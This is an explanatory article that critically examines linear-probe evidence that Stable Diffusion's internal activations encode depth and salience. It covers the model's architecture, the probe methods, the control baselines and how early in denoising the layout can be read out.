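# Linear probes for depth, salience and intrinsic image properties in latent diffusion models

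## How a latent diffusion model makes an image, and what there is to look for inside it

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description. It is a latent diffusion model, meaning that it starts from random noise and removes it in stages, working on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. Its developers trained version 1 on captioned images from the web, without labels for how far away objects are or which way surfaces face. Even so, the pictures it generates tend to look like coherent views of a three-dimensional scene, with objects arranged from near to far.

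Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, asked what explains this coherence. The network may have learned only many superficial correlations among words and pixel values, such as "street" going with grey at the bottom of the frame, and grey at the bottom going with car-coloured patches above it. Or it may form an internal description of the scene, with objects at various distances, on which the rest of the computation depends. Either process could produce plausible pictures, so the evidence has to come from the numbers the network computes along the way.

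### The autoencoder, the U-Net and the prompt

Most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people cannot perceive, and a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of it. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) put the training time of the strongest pixel-based models at 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. To reduce this, they first train an autoencoder on its own to compress images, then train a diffusion model to learn what the images contain.

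The autoencoder consists of an encoder $\mathcal{E}$, which turns an image $x$ into a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$, which turns the latent back into an image, $\mathcal{D}(z) \approx x$. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, which holds 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4, which holds 16,384. Some detail is lost, according to the card. The layout survives, so the top left of the latent corresponds to the top left of the picture, and each position covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The autoencoder was originally trained on OpenImages, a separate collection from the pictures used to train the rest of the system, according to Hugging Face's *Improved Autoencoders*.

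The network that removes the noise is a U-Net. It takes in a noisy latent, the current noise level and the prompt, and puts out an array of the same shape as the latent: its prediction of the noise. The first half of a U-Net reduces the resolution stage by stage, the second half restores it, and shortcuts between the halves carry fine detail across. Many of its layers are convolutions, which combine each position with its immediate neighbours. Others are attention layers, which have a much longer reach. They compute

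$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

Each position has a query vector (a row of $Q$), which the layer compares with a set of key vectors (the rows of $K$). The dimension of the query and key vectors is $d$, and the softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the value vectors (the rows of $V$). In self-attention the queries, keys and values all come from the image, so a position on the handle of a mug can use information from the far edge of the table. In cross-attention the queries come from the image but the keys and values come from the text, which is how the prompt affects the picture. The text vectors are the output of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions and that Stable Diffusion uses unchanged.

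Chen and colleagues list 16 self-attention layers in version 1, at four resolutions.

| Positions per side | Layers in the first half | Layers in the second half | Numbers per position | Pixels each position covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 320 | 8 by 8 |
| 32 | 2 | 3 | 640 | 16 by 16 |
| 16 | 2 | 3 | 1,280 | 32 by 32 |
| 8 | 1, at the lowest point between the halves | | 1,280 | 64 by 64 |

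A layer's activation is the array of numbers it outputs. At 16 positions per side, the activation contains 327,680 numbers, twenty times as many as the latent, and the network computes a new activation at every denoising step.

### Adding noise and taking it away

During training the noise is artificial, so the right answer is always available. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe for pixels, and latent diffusion applies it to latents. Take a clean latent $z_0$, draw an array $\epsilon$ of independent Gaussian noise, and mix the two:

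$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 along a fixed schedule. With the schedule in the model card, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.28 at the halfway level, so the clean latent is scaled to 53% and the noise to 85%. At level 1,000, the clean latent is scaled to only about 7%. The U-Net, written $\epsilon_\theta$, takes $z_t$, the level $t$ and the prompt $y$ as input, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y)\|^2$.

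A prediction of the noise is also, implicitly, a prediction of the finished picture. Put the network's output in place of $\epsilon$ in the mixing formula, subtract the noise term from both sides, and divide by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

This is the clean estimate. It would equal $z_0$ if the network predicted the noise perfectly. At high noise no network could do that, because many different clean latents, each with its own noise, add up to the same $z_t$. The noise prediction with the lowest expected squared error is then the average of the possible noises, weighted by their probability. The clean estimate is a linear function of the noise prediction, so it is also a probability-weighted average, taken over all the clean latents that fit what the network has been given.

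An early clean estimate therefore looks blurry when decoded into pixels. For the prompt "a red mug on a table", it might show a reddish smudge above a brownish band. If the handle could still end up on either side, the estimate averages the possibilities and shows a faint handle on both. The estimate is also fragile at this stage, because at the noisiest level the formula multiplies any error in the noise prediction by about 15. As the noise falls, fewer pictures remain possible and the estimate sharpens. Ho and colleagues observed this in a model trained directly on small images, where large-scale features appeared first and details last. Decoding the noisy latent $z_t$ from the same early step gives a picture full of static instead, so any description of what is visible at that step has to specify which of the two was decoded.

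To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) shows that each step of Ho and colleagues' method amounts to predicting the clean image, then using that prediction to sample a slightly less noisy version of the current one. Every step therefore depends on an estimate of the clean image, even though the network outputs only a prediction of the noise.

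The original sampling method passed through all 1,000 noise levels. In *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) found a way to produce good samples 10 to 50 times faster from a model trained the same way, and Chen and colleagues needed only 15 steps for their pictures. The faster samplers can also be deterministic, in which case the starting noise and the prompt determine the final picture. Denoising steps are numbered from the noisiest, step 1, whereas $t$ increases with noise.

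### One mug, five properties

Suppose the picture shows a red mug on a wooden table in front of a plain wall, with a lamp out of frame to the left. Five maps, each with a value at every pixel, describe different properties of the scene.

Salience separates the objects that draw the eye from their background. Here the mug's pixels get a 1 and all others get a 0. Chen and colleagues treat salience as a two-valued kind of depth, which is a reasonable first approximation, but salience doesn't always follow depth. For example, the front edge of the table is closer to the camera than the mug but still counts as background.

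Depth is the distance from the camera, a single positive number at each pixel. For example, the front edge of a table might be at 0.5 metres, a mug at 1 metre and the wall at 4 metres. A single photograph doesn't determine these distances, because a scene with every length ten times smaller would give the same image. Many methods therefore predict relative depth. Ke, Qu and colleagues (2025), who built the *Marigold* family of image-analysis models from Stable Diffusion, describe this as depth up to an unknown shift and scale. Some methods use inverse depth, $1/D$, which is larger for nearer objects. The three distances become 2, 1 and 0.25, so the half metre between the table edge and the mug takes up more of the range than the three metres between the mug and the wall. A score computed on inverse depth therefore depends mostly on getting the foreground right.

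The surface normal is the direction a surface faces, written as an arrow of length one. If the first coordinate points right, the second up and the third towards a camera held level, the normal is (0, 1, 0) everywhere on the tabletop. It is (0, 0, 1) at the middle of the mug's side and turns towards (1, 0, 0) at the mug's right-hand edge. Normals follow from how depth changes between neighbouring pixels, but a good depth map can still give poor normals, because a one-millimetre ripple hardly changes the depth of a tabletop but visibly tilts its normals. Ke and colleagues point out that normals computed from measured depth tend to be noisy on flat surfaces for this reason.

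Albedo is the colour that a surface has in itself. On the mug it is the same red all over, with no bright side and no dark side. Shading holds what albedo leaves out, the variation in brightness due to the light and the shape of the surface: bright on the left of the mug, dim on the right, dark where the mug casts a shadow on the table. For matt surfaces the two multiply:

$$\text{image} = \text{albedo} \times \text{shading}.$$

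One pixel on the dim side of the mug has albedo (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) in red, green and blue, and shading 0.5 under a white lamp. Multiplying the two gives the pixel's value, (0.40, 0.05, 0.05). Recovering albedo and shading from that value is harder, because a darker mug with albedo (0.50, 0.0625, 0.0625) under stronger light, with shading 0.8, gives exactly the same pixel. Anything that separates albedo from shading has to rely on the surroundings and on expectations about what mugs and lamps are like.

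The rule applies to values proportional to the amount of light, before the correction that ordinary image files apply for display. It fails for gloss, so Ke and colleagues use a version with a remainder, $I = A \cdot S + R$, where $R$ contains highlights and other effects that the product misses. If the glaze on the mug reflects the lamp at our pixel and adds 0.30 to each channel, the result is (0.70, 0.35, 0.35), a pale pink that multiplying the red albedo by white light would not produce. Maps of this sort, including depth and normals, are called intrinsic images.

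### What a linear probe can tell

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed a simple way to find out what a layer represents. They freeze the network and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from the layer's activations $h$. The probe computes $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are the only parameters trained. They compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

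To predict a map such as depth, the probe works on one position at a time. At a layer with 1,280 numbers per position, it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get its prediction for that patch of the picture. It uses the same weights at every position. The probe cannot compare a patch with its neighbours, and it has no information about where the patch is in the frame unless the activation contains that information.

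Linear probes are deliberately weak. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt determine the final picture, including the depth of everything in it. A powerful enough probe could in principle run the whole generation itself and work out the distance to the mug from the starting noise. Its success would reflect the probe's computation rather than the network's. A linear probe can do very little computation of its own, so it tests whether the network has already put depth into a form that is easy to read.

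Later layers of a network cannot contain more information about an image than its pixels do, but they can make that information easier for a linear probe to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone standing in front of the animal. They also measured the effect in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. A linear probe on the input pixels named the wrong class 99% of the time, while a probe on the last block of layers did so 31% of the time.

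Even a simple linear probe can overstate what a network has learned. With thousands of features and few training examples, it can fit chance patterns in the data, so only its score on unseen examples counts. A probe can also do well on an untrained network. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, passing the images through layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Chen and colleagues therefore ran their probes on a randomised copy of Stable Diffusion as well, so that they could credit training only with the difference in scores. A poor score is inconclusive, because the property may be present in a form that no weighted sum of the features can extract.

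A good probe score doesn't show that the network uses the property. Suppose one layer's activations give the distance to the mug perfectly, but every later layer ignores the combination of numbers that the probe reads. The probe would still produce excellent depth maps, yet erasing that combination would not change the image. This is plausible because, to produce a convincing mug, the network has to determine how sharp each region is, how large the objects are and how high in the frame they sit, all of which correlate with distance. A probe could add these up into a usable depth map even if the network never computes the sum itself. A good score is therefore compatible with a model that has learned only surface regularities.

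Testing whether the model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention. Researchers change the activation so that the probe's output changes, continue the generation, and check whether the image changes to match. Fine-tuning the network lightly, for example with low-rank adapters (small trainable corrections to its frozen weights), can instead show how little extra training Stable Diffusion needs to produce depth or albedo maps. However, the altered network is no longer quite the one that generated the original image.

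## Reading foreground and depth from activations with one matrix

To train a linear probe for depth, researchers need the activations that the network produced while making a picture, and a depth map of the same picture. The activations are easy to record, but nobody can measure depth in a scene that never existed. Chen and colleagues instead ran existing image-analysis networks on the finished pictures and treated the output as correct. Their scores therefore measure how well a probe agrees with those networks, which make mistakes of their own.

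### 617 labelled pictures

The team generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, each from a different prompt and starting noise, in 15 denoising steps. The prompts came from part of LAION-Aesthetics v2, a collection of captioned web images that Stable Diffusion's developers had also used to fine-tune the model. The team saved the prompt and starting noise for each image, so they could rerun its generation and record any layer's activations at any step.

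The salience targets came from TRACER, a network that outlines the objects that stand out in a picture. The depth targets came from MiDaS, which estimates relative inverse depth from a single image. Targets that come from another model instead of a measurement are called pseudo-labels. Both networks took the finished picture as input, so the probes for step 3 and step 15 have the same target, the layout of the final image.

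They then discarded 38% of the pictures. They removed violent and sexually explicit images by hand, along with visually corrupted ones (about 10% of the set), since a depth network trained on natural photographs is unreliable on distorted objects. They also dropped images with no real depth, such as black-and-white comic art, and images in which TRACER found no salient object. That left 617 images, 246 for training and 371 for testing. The results therefore apply to generated pictures with a clear subject and visible depth, and are little evidence of what the activations contain when the model draws something like a comic page.

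### The two probes

Let $a$ be the activation of one self-attention layer at one denoising step, with $n$ positions per side and $c$ numbers per position. The salience probe computes

$$\hat m = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Up}(a W_m)\big), \qquad W_m \in \mathbb{R}^{c \times 2},$$

and the depth probe computes

$$\hat d = \text{Up}(a W_d), \qquad W_d \in \mathbb{R}^{c \times 1}.$$

The matrix product treats each position separately. $\text{Up}$ then enlarges the resulting grid by interpolation, by a factor of $512/n$ in height and width, to match the 512-pixel label. The salience probe gives each pixel two scores, one for "salient" and one for "background", and the softmax turns them into probabilities. The depth probe gives each pixel one number, its predicted inverse depth.

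Training changes only the matrices $W_m$ and $W_d$. For salience, it minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct class. For depth, it minimises the Huber loss. For an error $e$ at a pixel and a fixed threshold $\delta$, this loss is $e^2/2$ when $|e| \le \delta$ and $\delta(|e| - \delta/2)$ otherwise. With a threshold of 1, an error of 3 gives a loss of 2.5, whereas half its square would be 4.5. A patch of badly wrong labels therefore affects the weights less than it would under a squared error.

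Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps, or 240 probes per property. They used the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes through the data for every probe.

In a layer with 16 positions per side and 1,280 numbers per position, the activation for our picture of the red mug on its table is a grid of 256 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. The salience matrix has 2,560 weights and the depth matrix has 1,280. At a cell in the middle of the mug, the salience matrix might give weighted sums of 1.2 for salient and −0.8 for background. The softmax depends only on the difference, 2.0, and gives $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$ as the probability that the cell is salient. The loss at that cell is 0.13 if TRACER marked its pixels as salient and 2.13 if it marked them as background. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

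The classification depends only on the difference between the salient and background scores, so the 2,560 weights can be reduced to 1,280 by subtracting the background column from the salient column. The result is a single direction in activation space. A cell is classified as salient if its activation points along that direction and as background if it points the other way. Chen and colleagues similarly describe training a probe as a search for the axis that best aligns with the property.

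The enlargement recovers some of the precision lost to cells of 32 by 32 pixels. If the difference between the two scores is +3 at the centre of one cell and −1 at the centre of the next, linear interpolation makes it cross zero three quarters of the way between them, so the edge of the mask falls 24 pixels from the first centre. Slightly different scores would move the edge by a few pixels. This probably helps to explain why the predicted masks picked up people's limbs and the legs of chairs, even from a layer whose cells cover 16 by 16 pixels.

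To score a mask, the team gave each pixel its likelier class and computed the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of the two masks divided by the sum of their areas. Counting in cells to keep the numbers small, suppose TRACER's mask of the mug covers 40 cells, the probe also marks 40, and they share 34:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times 34}{40 + 40} = 0.85.$$

The probe misses six cells of the mug and wrongly marks six cells of table or wall. It gets 244 of 256 cells right, an accuracy of 95%. That figure overstates how well the probe finds the mug, because a probe that marked nothing would still get 84%, with a Dice coefficient of 0.

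For depth, the score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error across pixels, so lower is better.

### Scores at the last step

At denoising step 15, linear probes on the self-attention layers in the second half of the U-Net achieved an average Dice coefficient of 0.85 for foreground and an average RMSE of 0.47 for depth on the 371 test images. The best results on a copy of the network with randomised weights were 0.30 and 0.95. Most of the improvement during denoising came in the first five steps.

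The team published depth errors at the last step for six of the layers, as part of a test of a modified training loss.

| Layer | Positions per side | RMSE, standard loss | RMSE, with smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the U-Net, layer 1 | 16 | 0.559 | 0.583 |
| First half, layer 2 | 16 | 0.519 | 0.545 |
| Lowest point | 8 | 0.594 | 0.639 |
| Second half, layer 1 | 16 | 0.474 | 0.501 |
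| Second half, layer 2 | 16 | 0.485 | 0.511 |
| Second half, layer 3 | 16 | 0.522 | 0.543 |

The layer at the lowest point does worst, but its grid has only 64 cells. Even a perfect set of 64 depths would miss the outline of the mug once enlarged to 512 pixels, so some of the error comes from the grid rather than from what the layer represents. The layers with 16 positions per side can be compared more fairly because they have the same grid and the same number of weights. Two of the three in the second half do better than both of those in the first half, and the third is about level with the better one. Depth seems to be easier to read after the network has combined information across the whole picture, but it doesn't keep getting easier, since the error rises from 0.474 to 0.522 within the second half.

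Depth usually changes very little between neighbouring pixels in a large image, so many depth-estimation methods use a smoothness penalty to discourage sudden changes. Here the penalty raised the error at all six layers, and the differences were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid. Neighbouring cells are 32 or 64 pixels apart, so one can fall on the mug and the next on the wall behind it, a drop in inverse depth from 1 to 0.25. The penalty pushes both predictions towards the middle, which makes both wrong.

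Probes on the convolutional layers generally performed worse for both properties, and only started to improve at the coarsest resolution, 8 positions per side. The researchers suggest this is because depth requires context from the whole picture. At the finest resolution, a 3 by 3 convolutional filter spans 24 by 24 pixels, and a patch of brown wood that size could be at any distance. At the coarsest, the same filter spans 192 by 192 pixels, which might include the whole mug and some of the wall.

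That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. Many convolutional layers come after attention layers and receive information that attention has already gathered from across the image. The network also adds each layer's output as a correction to what it already carries. A low score for one layer means that this correction doesn't express depth linearly, but the network may still carry depth past that layer.

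### How much credit belongs to the training

The gap between 0.85 and 0.30 looks enormous. The 0.30, however, is a weaker reference point than it appears.

Marking every pixel as salient, without using a network, gives a Dice coefficient of $2f/(1+f)$ when the object fills a fraction $f$ of the frame. This baseline reaches 0.30 when the object fills 18% of the frame, and the objects in the test set are probably larger than that. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues moved the masks by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, and the moved masks still had a median Dice coefficient of 0.46 with the originals. A round object with that much overlap would be about 340 pixels in diameter and fill roughly a third of the frame. Marking every pixel as salient would then score about 0.5, well above the random network's score.

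A trained probe most likely does worse than that because of how it turns probabilities into a mask. If the features contain nothing useful, the probe minimizes cross-entropy by assigning every pixel a salience probability equal to the overall frequency of salient pixels. When that frequency is about a third, "background" is the more likely class everywhere, so the mask is nearly empty and the Dice coefficient is near zero, even if the probe has learned the frequency correctly. The control's low score therefore reflects the rule of choosing the more likely class as well as the lack of information.

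A fairer baseline for foreground would be a fixed disc in the middle of the frame, because people tend to put their subject near the centre and Stable Diffusion was trained on their pictures. A disc 340 pixels across would score 0.72 against a round object of the same size whose centre was 75 pixels away, and less against objects of other shapes and sizes. The equivalent baseline for depth is the average of the 246 training maps, which would presumably be near at the bottom and far at the top, as in any picture with a floor or a street. Chen and colleagues report neither baseline. They argue that the probes are unlikely to have memorised where objects are, because the data cover people, vehicles, furniture, animals and machinery. That variety is good evidence against a probe that recognises only certain kinds of object, but it does little to rule out one that predicts a central blob, since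 a chair and a dog can both be in the middle of the frame.

Loos (2025), in *An analysis of representation similarities in latent diffusion models*, found that the features of diffusion models are sensitive to absolute position in the image. A probe that reads such features could reproduce an average depth map without using anything specific to the scene. The salience probe does pick up more than position, because its sample predictions trace a chair leg, which a blob based only on position couldn't do. It is unknown how much of the 0.85 depends on that extra information.

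Chen and colleagues also do not specify which latents they fed into the randomised network they used as a control. If the latents came from the trained model's own run, the control received a nearly finished picture at step 15, and its failure shows that the architecture alone doesn't turn a picture into depth that a probe can read. If the randomised network did its own denoising, it would have produced rubbish at every step, and its activations would have contained no mug to find. A probe would then fail however good or bad random features are, so the comparison would be very weak evidence about the value of training.

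Training both probes with the same settings raises a smaller doubt. Activations in a randomised network may be much larger or smaller than in the trained one, so a learning rate that suits one probe can leave the other badly trained after the same number of passes over the data.

A control can also leave out the network altogether. Doğan, Leuze and Schöttl (2026) did this in *Geometry Without Coordinates*, using a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that they had trained to produce depth and segmentation maps from LiDAR, the distance readings of a laser scanner on a car. Their linear probes predicted what kind of thing each laser point had hit. For the control, they replaced the features with random Gaussian numbers, which kept the input the same width but removed its content. They matched the mean and spread of each channel, which is one of the $c$ numbers at every position.

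They scored the probes by intersection over union, which is the area where two masks overlap divided by the total area they cover (34 out of 46 cells for the mug, or 0.74). They then averaged this over the classes. The best probe on real features reached 0.231, while the probes on noise stayed at about 0.035. We can't infer from the 0.231 what Stable Diffusion learned from captioned images, because this network had been trained further on depth and segmentation maps. The noise control would work just as well on the original model.

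A probe that gets noise as input can still learn how common each class is and fit accidental patterns in its training examples, so beating the noise control rules out both as explanations for a good score. It doesn't rule out that an untrained network would do as well, since any network that passes its input along in some form will beat pure noise. Doğan and colleagues also take the result as confirmation that their probes don't exploit the projection geometry, meaning where each laser point lands in the camera's view. They withheld the point coordinates from the probe, but the features could still encode height in the frame, which a probe could use to predict "road" at the bottom and "building" at the top. Noise has no position information either, so the gap of 0.2 doesn't separate information about position from information about the scene.

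The random-network control is the stricter of the two if it is given real latents, because it keeps the image and the network's architecture and removes only the training. However, a network can also learn position during training, so separating position from scene content requires a comparison with the average map or the central blob.

Overfitting is less of a worry. On a 16 × 16 grid, the 246 training images supply 62,976 cells for a depth probe with 1,280 weights. Cells from the same image resemble one another, so the effective number of examples is much smaller, closer to the number of images, and a probe could still fit chance patterns. However, the scores come from 371 other images with different prompts.

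### What an error of 0.47 amounts to

A Dice coefficient has a fixed scale from 0 to 1. An RMSE has the scale of the labels, and the output of MiDaS has no natural unit. To judge whether 0.47 is small, we need the spread of the label maps. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$, the share of the variance that the probe explains is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

If Chen and colleagues rescaled the maps to a standard deviation of 1, which is a common choice, the probe explains 78% of the variance and the probe on the random network explains 10%. But they don't give the scaling in their paper or in the README of their code repository. They also don't say whether they fitted a shift and a scale to each prediction before scoring it, as researchers often do with relative depth.

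The ratio of the two errors is safer because the unit cancels. The square of 0.47/0.95 is 0.24, so the trained network's probe has roughly a quarter of the control's squared error. If we assume that the control did at least as well as guessing the same value for every pixel, the standard deviation of the labels is at least 0.95, and the trained network's probe explains at least 76% of the variance. A badly trained control would break that assumption, and for the reasons above we can't exclude one.

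*From Pixels to Pictures*, a student project by Kulkarni, Tsai and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, repeated the experiment with linear probes trained on 617 images from Stable Diffusion v1.4. The salience probe again reached a Dice coefficient of 0.85. The project has not been peer-reviewed, and it is only a partial check. The original team also kept 617 images, so the two projects probably used the same ones, and the repeat tests the method more than whether the result holds for other images.

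For depth, the students measured the correlation between the predicted map and the MiDaS map, which doesn't depend on the unit. Their table gives a linear correlation of 0.74 and their text gives 0.84 for the same result, so one must be a mistake. The squares of these correlations are 55% and 71%, both below 78%, which would require a correlation of at least 0.88. Kulkarni and colleagues used a different layer, the first one with 64 positions per side in the second half of the network, and found that it worked better than all the others. The difference in layers might explain the students' lower figure, or the assumption about scaling might be wrong. A cautious reading is that one matrix recovers between half and three quarters of the variation in MiDaS's maps, which is a lot for a weighted sum.

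### Agreement with TRACER and MiDaS

The labels contain errors. Random errors, such as a ragged edge around the mug, make even a perfect probe look worse than it is, but consistent errors can inflate a probe's score. Suppose MiDaS labels the mountains in a landscape painting on the wall as far away, as if the painting were a window. A probe that repeats this error will score higher there than one that correctly predicts a flat wall.

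A shortcut shared by MiDaS and the probe would have the same effect on a larger scale. Many generated pictures have a sharp subject against a blurred background, like photographs taken with shallow focus. If MiDaS uses blur as a sign of distance and the activations encode blur, the probe's output will match the MiDaS label even if the generator represents only sharpness. Good agreement with MiDaS shows that the activations contain, in linear form, much of what MiDaS extracts from the finished image. Whether that information is geometric depends partly on how MiDaS estimates depth.

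Depth estimates for a generated picture can't be checked by measurement, because the objects in it have no true distance from a camera. The scene may not even be consistent. For example, a table's legs might not all be able to reach the same floor. MiDaS will produce a depth map for it anyway. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by removing visibly distorted images, but this meant they tested their probes on the pictures where the generator had done well.

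Salience poses a further difficulty because it depends on where people look. In a picture of a crowded market, TRACER marks only some objects as salient, and another labelling network could reasonably mark different ones. A probe trained on TRACER's masks learns which objects TRACER tends to mark, along with the boundaries of objects.

Finally, the same generator made the training and test pictures, with the same sampler and prompts from the same collection, and the same two networks labelled them. Testing on new prompts and noise is enough to show that the probes don't just memorise pictures, but not that the same matrix would work on scenes the generator didn't make, or on prompts unlike the captions used to fine-tune it.

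Testing the probes on photographs with laser-measured depth would address several of these problems. A researcher could encode each photograph into a latent, add noise with the mixing formula, run the U-Net once and apply a probe to the activation. The depth labels would then be measurements, and the images would not come from the generator. Chen and colleagues have released the weights of all their probes, so the test would need little new training. The central-blob and average-depth baselines would take even less computation, since they require only the label maps.

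## How early the readouts work, and whether the model's own estimate already shows as much

Chen and colleagues trained probes for the 15 denoising steps, all to predict the layout of the finished picture, so the scores show how early in generation a linear probe can recover that layout. The scores rose steeply over the first five steps and changed little afterwards. The team also fed the latents from the same steps to the autoencoder and trained probes on one of its self-attention layers.

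| Average score | Step 5 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience, U-Net (Dice, higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Salience, autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Depth, U-Net (RMSE, lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Depth, autoencoder | 0.96 | 0.84 |

By step 5 the U-Net's salience score had almost reached its final value. The depth score kept improving slowly, with squared error falling by about another fifth between steps 5 and 15. The published control scores for the randomised network are from step 15 only, so there is no control for the earlier scores.

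In the sample pictures, the probe outlined the salient object by step 2 and recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5. The latents decoded at those steps look like static to a person. TRACER, which supplied the salience labels, did not detect the objects in them, and MiDaS failed on the hotel room until step 11. Chen and colleagues also cite independent work by Kim and colleagues, who found that depth appears early in a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, though they read it with small nonlinear networks.

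### How much of the picture is in an early latent

Stable Diffusion's published noise schedule lets us calculate how much of a clean latent is mixed into the input at each step. Each noise level $s$ adds noise with variance $\beta_s$, and $\sqrt{\beta_s}$ rises evenly from $\sqrt{0.00085}$ to $\sqrt{0.012}$ over the 1,000 levels. The clean latent's share of the variance at level $t$ is then

$$\bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

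The table gives the result of this calculation, assuming that the 15 steps are evenly spaced from level 1,000 to level 1.

| Denoising step | Noise level of its input | Clean latent's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 929 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 715 | 7.5% |
| 11 | 286 | 61% |
| 12 | 215 | 73% |

At each step, TRACER and MiDaS ran on a picture decoded from a slightly cleaner latent than the U-Net received, because Chen and colleagues decoded the step's output, which is the next step's input. The latent was therefore about 73% signal when MiDaS first succeeded on the hotel room, whereas the probe had recovered the room from activations computed on a latent that was 7.5% signal.

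These percentages depend on where the sampler starts. According to *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps Are Flawed*, some samplers skip the noisiest level. If this sampler started near level 925, the percentages would be about 2% at step 2 and 11% at step 5.

A large shape can be detected even when the image accounts for only 1.1% of the noisy latent's variance, or about 10% of its amplitude. Suppose the salient object fills a third of the frame, or about 1,365 of the latent's 4,096 positions, and differs from the background by one standard deviation in one of the four channels. In the noisy latent this difference shrinks to 0.10. Averaging over the object and over the background reduces the noise in the comparison to about 0.03, roughly a third of the difference. The U-Net also combines information over large areas, and the prompt indicates what sort of object to expect. Fine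 details such as an edge or a chair leg are harder to detect because they cover few positions, so averaging removes less of the noise.

The schedule may also lead the network to find a layout where none exists. The same paper reports that common schedules never reach pure noise during training. By the calculation above, Stable Diffusion's noisiest training input is still 0.5% signal. Generation, however, starts from pure noise, and the paper attributes the model's inability to make very bright or very dark pictures to this mismatch. The network probably treats the average of the starting noise, which is close to zero, as a faint trace of medium brightness. It could likewise pick up a rough arrangement of light and dark areas from chance patterns in the noise, then build the picture around it.

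A deterministic sampler fixes the final layout from the start, so the percentages also don't limit what a network could work out. Generation changes only how hard the layout is to extract.

### What the autoencoder's low scores mean

At step 5, the probe on the autoencoder did no better than the probe on the randomised U-Net, which had a salience score of 0.30 and a depth error of 0.95. By step 15, the latent was finished and the autoencoder's salience score had risen to 0.71, but its depth error was still 0.84. Chen and colleagues conclude that the U-Net has a much stronger representation of depth than the autoencoder.

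This is true of linear representations, but the finished latent contains all the depth information in the labels. The labels came from decoding that same latent into a picture and running MiDaS on it, so repeating those two steps reproduces them exactly. The linear probe's error of 0.84 shows only that no single weighted sum of the numbers at each position in that layer gives a good depth map.

The autoencoder result makes it less likely that the U-Net probes scored well because the latents already encode depth linearly and the U-Net passes it along. It suggests that the U-Net must first process the latents before a linear probe can read depth well, especially in the first five steps. It leaves open whether this processing produces anything beyond the U-Net's current estimate of the final image.

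### The picture that MiDaS never saw

Chen and colleagues decoded the noisy latent and gave the result to TRACER and MiDaS, so they compared a probe on the network's activations with readouts from a picture that was still very noisy. They did not decode the clean estimate, the network's current best guess at the finished latent, which at step 5 might show a blurry but recognisable hotel room. If so, the early probe scores would show that the network forms a rough layout early, as expected of a model that refines pictures from coarse to fine.

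The network computes the clean estimate from its activations, together with the noisy latent and the prompt. Let $d$ be the depth map of the finished picture, $a$ the activations of one layer, $z_t$ the noisy latent, $y$ the prompt and $\hat z_0$ the clean estimate. Write $I(d;x)$ for the mutual information between $d$ and $x$, meaning how much knowing $x$ reduces uncertainty about $d$. Then

$$I(d;\hat z_0)\;\le\; I(d;a,z_t,y)\;=\;I(d;z_t,y).$$

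This follows from the data-processing inequality, by which a calculation can't add information about something beyond what its inputs contain. The clean estimate therefore can't contain more information about the final depth than the quantities used to compute it. The equality holds because the activations are computed from the noisy latent and the prompt, so they add no information to those two.

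The activations, together with the noisy latent and prompt, therefore always contain at least as much information as the estimate. A probe of the activations may outperform a readout of the estimate only because the activations hold the same information in a more convenient form. Researchers can still measure usable information, which is how much a given input reduces the prediction error of a chosen family of readouts, such as linear probes or small neural networks. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input. The useful comparison is therefore between a readout of the estimate alone and an equally capable readout of both the estimate and the activations.

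There is reason to expect some gain from probing the activations, because the averaging in an early clean estimate can hide differences in depth. Suppose one patch is equally likely to become a near white object or a far black background, while another will certainly be a grey wall at middle distance. Both are grey in the clean estimate. If inverse depth is 1 for the near object and 0.25 for the background, the best prediction is 0.625 for the first patch and perhaps 0.4 for the wall. If the network's activations differ between the two patches, a probe could predict depth better than any readout of the two grey patches alone. Whether Stable Diffusion's activations differ in this way has to be tested.

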